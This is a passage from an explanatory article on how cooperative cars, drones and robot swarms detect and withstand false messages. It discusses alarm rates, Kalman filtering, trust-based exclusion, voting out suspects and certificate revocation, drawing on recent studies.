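The simulation also produced a chain reaction. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and car A behind it began to move. Car A accurately reported its own movement, and car B responded by moving too. Car B could not have avoided this by ignoring the attacker's messages, because it was responding to car A's report. A defence that blamed car A would have misidentified it as an attacker.

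### How many alarms are real

CAD's headline figures are 91.5 per cent detection and 3 per cent false positives. At ten frames a second, 3 per cent per frame means 18 false alarms a minute. The car clearly can't stop for each one. It could respond only when three frames in a row trigger the alarm. If errors are independent, the rate falls to

0.03³ × 36,000 = 0.97, or about one false alarm an hour

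But errors usually persist from one frame to the next. Suppose 80 per cent of false alarms are followed by another in the next frame, while the overall rate stays at 3 per cent. The car then gets about 140 runs an hour of three or more consecutive false alarms. Waiting for the third frame also delays the response to a real attack by at least 0.2 seconds, in which the van travels 2.8 metres.

If attacks are rare, say one in every 10,000 encounters, most alarms are false even when the robot decides once per encounter instead of once per frame.

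| In 10,000 encounters | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack | 1 | 0.915 |
| Without an attack | 9,999 | 300 |

Only about 0.3 per cent of the alarms are real. If a second check with the same error rates had to agree before an alarm was raised, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 8 per cent of alarms would be real. The detection rate would fall from 91.5 to 84 per cent.

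An alarm can be worth responding to even when most alarms are false. There are about 330 false alarms for each real one, so a response is worthwhile if it prevents more than 330 times as much harm in a real attack as one needless response causes. If the car slows down and loses three seconds at each alarm, it loses about 16 minutes for each real attack, which is worth losing to avoid a crash. But if the car made an emergency stop at each alarm, and more than one in 330 needless stops caused a crash, the defence would cause more crashes than it prevented, even if every real attack would otherwise have ended in one. The car should therefore respond mildly at first and brake hard only if it has further evidence of danger.

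### Drones with missing and false measurements

A robot can also discount suspect data and rely for a while on what it already knows. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) tested this with two small drones that had to stay 0.9 metres apart while moving. Each drone used its camera to detect a ground vehicle that served as a common landmark. It calculated its position relative to the landmark and radioed this to the other drone. The difference between the two positions gave the spacing.

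The calculation depends on the size of the detected box:

distance = focal length × true width / width in the image

To a camera with a focal length of 900 pixels, a landmark half a metre wide appears 150 pixels wide at 3 metres. If an attack makes its bounding box 30 per cent wider, the calculated distance falls to 2.3 metres.

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani group image attacks by two effects. If the detector misclassifies the landmark, for example as an aeroplane, the drone has no position measurement for that frame. If the detector puts the box in the wrong place, the drone gets a false measurement.

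To cope with both, each drone uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with new measurements:

prediction = last position + velocity × time

new position = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain is larger when the prediction is less certain. If the position measurement is missing, the filter skips that correction and relies on the prediction. The uncertainty then grows until the detector finds the landmark again. If there are several measurements, the filter rejects those too far from the prediction and uses the closest of the rest. The distance limit grows with the uncertainty, so a run of missing measurements also makes it easier for the filter to accept a false one.

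The researchers ran 16 experiments, attacking only one drone. The table gives the typical error in the spacing.

| Attack | Experiments | Error, metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.06 |
| Landmark missed 20 to 80% of the time | 8 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Landmark missed 95% of the time | 2 | 0.32 and 0.62 |
| Ten false boxes per detection, altered by 15% | 1 | 0.12 |
| The same, altered by 30, 45 or 75% | 3 | 0.20–0.25 |
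| Landmark missed 20% of the time, plus five false boxes | 1 | 0.12 |

The drones tolerated missing measurements well. Even when the detector missed the landmark 80 per cent of the time, the error was at most 12 centimetres. At 95 per cent, the attacked drone often hovered in place and the formation drifted. False boxes did more damage at moderate levels. In the experiment with 30 per cent alterations, the filter picked a wrong measurement after about 11 seconds, which caused a large position error. The extra boxes also increased the average processing time from 35 to 41 milliseconds per step.

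These experiments used real drones but not real image attacks. The researchers created the missing and false detections by hand, and a motion capture system supplied the velocity and orientation that an onboard system would normally estimate. They also left out the part of their system that detects compromised robots. The results therefore show how well the filter works without that part and with accurate velocity data. An error of 0.1 metres per second in an onboard velocity estimate would shift the predicted position by 20 centimetres after two seconds without a measurement.

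### Swarms that wait for agreement

Robots with more time can collect further observations before they act. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 12 small robots agree on the colour of a landmark. To check a claim, a robot had to drive to within about 10 centimetres of the tag that identified the right landmark and read it.

Each robot stakes some of its reputation on its report, and the swarm decides once the stakes reach two thirds of the possible total. With 12 robots of equal reputation, that takes eight reports. Four attackers can't block a decision by staying silent, because the eight honest robots are enough to reach it. They also can't form a majority of eight reports unless an honest robot mistakenly agrees with them.

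The physical robots never reached a wrong agreement in 200 trials, 160 of which included one to four attackers. However, only 40 trials had four attackers, so the true failure rate with four could be as high as 7 per cent. In 400 longer simulated trials with four attackers, the attackers gained control five times.

Caution slowed the robots considerably. In the simulations, the first agreement took an average of 6 minutes, falling to 3.7 minutes after about five agreements as the attackers lost reputation. In the physical trials, some attackers slowed the other robots by forming a wall in front of the landmark. Attackers can therefore also obstruct a robot that moves to get a better view. This method suits robots surveying a forest, but it is far too slow for robots at a junction.

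In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) have each robot ignore a neighbour until the trust readings are clearly in its favour, whereas the method by Yemini and colleagues lets a robot use a neighbour's data until the readings count against it. Each robot calculates a range for the neighbour's average reading and accepts the neighbour only when the whole range is above one half. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every reading, would eventually accept a malicious neighbour by chance. These ranges are wide enough to keep that risk below a chosen limit however often the robot checks.

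One experiment tested the method on five honest robots trying to agree on a heading while three malicious robots posed as nine. In 35 trials, the honest robots never accepted a malicious message. With a comparison method that began by trusting neighbours, they accepted about 70 malicious messages per trial, and the group always ended up on a heading outside the range of the honest robots' initial headings.

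It took an average of 40 readings per neighbour before every honest robot was trusted. At ten readings a second, that would be four seconds, during which the ego car would ignore an honest warning about the van. A builder could avoid this by having the car accept warnings from unknown agents immediately, but accept reports of an empty road only from trusted agents.

In a second test, three robots built a map together while an attacker replaced 90 per cent of one robot's messages with data from a falsified map. Without the defence, the shared map contained an obstacle that did not exist and hid a real hazard. When the robots used the defence, their map differed by about 2 centimetres on average from one built without an attack.

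Defences can also do harm when there is no attack. In simulated drone missions without an attacker, *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) reports four crashed drones over 12 missions with one defence switched on and one crashed drone without it. These numbers are too small to show that the defence caused the extra crashes, but any comparison of defences should include crashes.

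### Voting robots out

A swarm can also expel suspects permanently. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), robots estimate what share of a floor is white and regularly submit lists of suspects. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. Malicious robots also submit lists, accusing the honest robots whose estimates are closest to the average.

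The outcome depended strongly on when newcomers could vote. In one simulated test, all the newcomers were malicious, and each removal let in two more. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they expelled honest robots and took over. When they needed ten valid estimates, the malicious share rose to as much as 80 per cent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more malicious robots joined. Honest robots lost their places under both rules, but fewer did under the ten-estimate rule.

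Zakir and colleagues also tested four settings once each with eight real robots, and the swarm shrank in much the same way as in simulation. One run per setting is too few to show how reliably the rule works. The simulations show that a removal rule gives attackers a new target, especially if they can easily return under another identity.

### Reporting and revocation

When the ego car stops trusting a sender, other cars still accept the sender's messages. Protecting those cars requires an authority that can revoke the sender's certificates. *Mode 0* (2026) proposes emergency messages that vehicles must obey. It relies on vehicles to tell a misbehaviour authority whenever their own sensors contradict a message, and acknowledges that this works worst for hazards beyond sensor range. Vehicles also keep accepting a revoked certificate until the revocation reaches them.

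The authority needs evidence it can check. The signed message shows what the sender reported, and the accuser's sensor data show what the accuser claims to have detected. But the accuser may be lying, or someone may have spoofed its position. Reports from several viewpoints are stronger evidence, though TrustFlip's objects could make several honest vehicles accuse another honest vehicle. A single disputed object is therefore weak grounds for revocation. *IPEK* (2026) revokes a vehicle only after its trust score stays below a threshold for several rounds in a row. This protects honest vehicles from a brief burst of complaints, but it delays the removal of attackers.

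Telling other vehicles that a car has been banned also takes time. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that revocation lists need frequent, bandwidth-heavy updates, which are hard to deliver to moving vehicles. *CATS* (2025) proposes certificates that expire within 24 hours, so a banned car would have at most a day to deceive vehicles that missed the update. The owner of a banned car could have it inspected and certified again, which would help owners whose cars were hacked or had a faulty sensor.

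Current regulation largely leaves manufacturers to decide how a car responds to conflicting reports. UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to new cars in the European Union since July 2024, requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks and to monitor and respond to attacks. It lists false vehicle-to-vehicle messages as a threat and calls for checks that messages are authentic and unaltered, but it does not prescribe what a car should do when two authentic messages conflict.

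### Attacks that look like normal driving

Reporting fails if cars can't recognise false messages. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) warned that a fake vehicle with plausible motion is hard to detect without certificates or sensors. SixPack v2, an attack by a car with valid certificates, exploits the same weakness. The car reports that it is braking hard while it drives on, then gradually brings its reported position back to its real one. Each message is consistent with the ones before it, so checking the messages alone reveals little wrong.

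In *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack in Luxembourg traffic with 27 attackers among 536 vehicles. They compared cameras at up to 43 traffic lights with F2MD, a system that checks whether messages are plausible and collects the vehicles' reports centrally. The cameras' software raised an alarm if no vehicle was within 2 metres of a reported position.

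F2MD got less precise as more cars took part. With 10 per cent of the available cars reporting, slightly more than 40 per cent of the messages it flagged were false. With all of them reporting, the share fell to about 23 per cent. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of partly redundant reports. Many cars running the same check on the same messages add little independent evidence, and an authority that only counted accusations could revoke the credentials of honest cars.

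The cameras produced no false positives in any of the tests. Their overall score implies that, with the best coverage, they detected about 89 per cent of the false messages. They succeeded because they compared the messages with the road itself. However, they can do this only near junctions where they are installed, and the study assumes that nobody has hacked them.

The perfect precision would also be hard to reproduce on a real street. The researchers note that satellite positions can be off by 1 to 5 metres between tall buildings, so an honest car could easily exceed the 2-metre limit.
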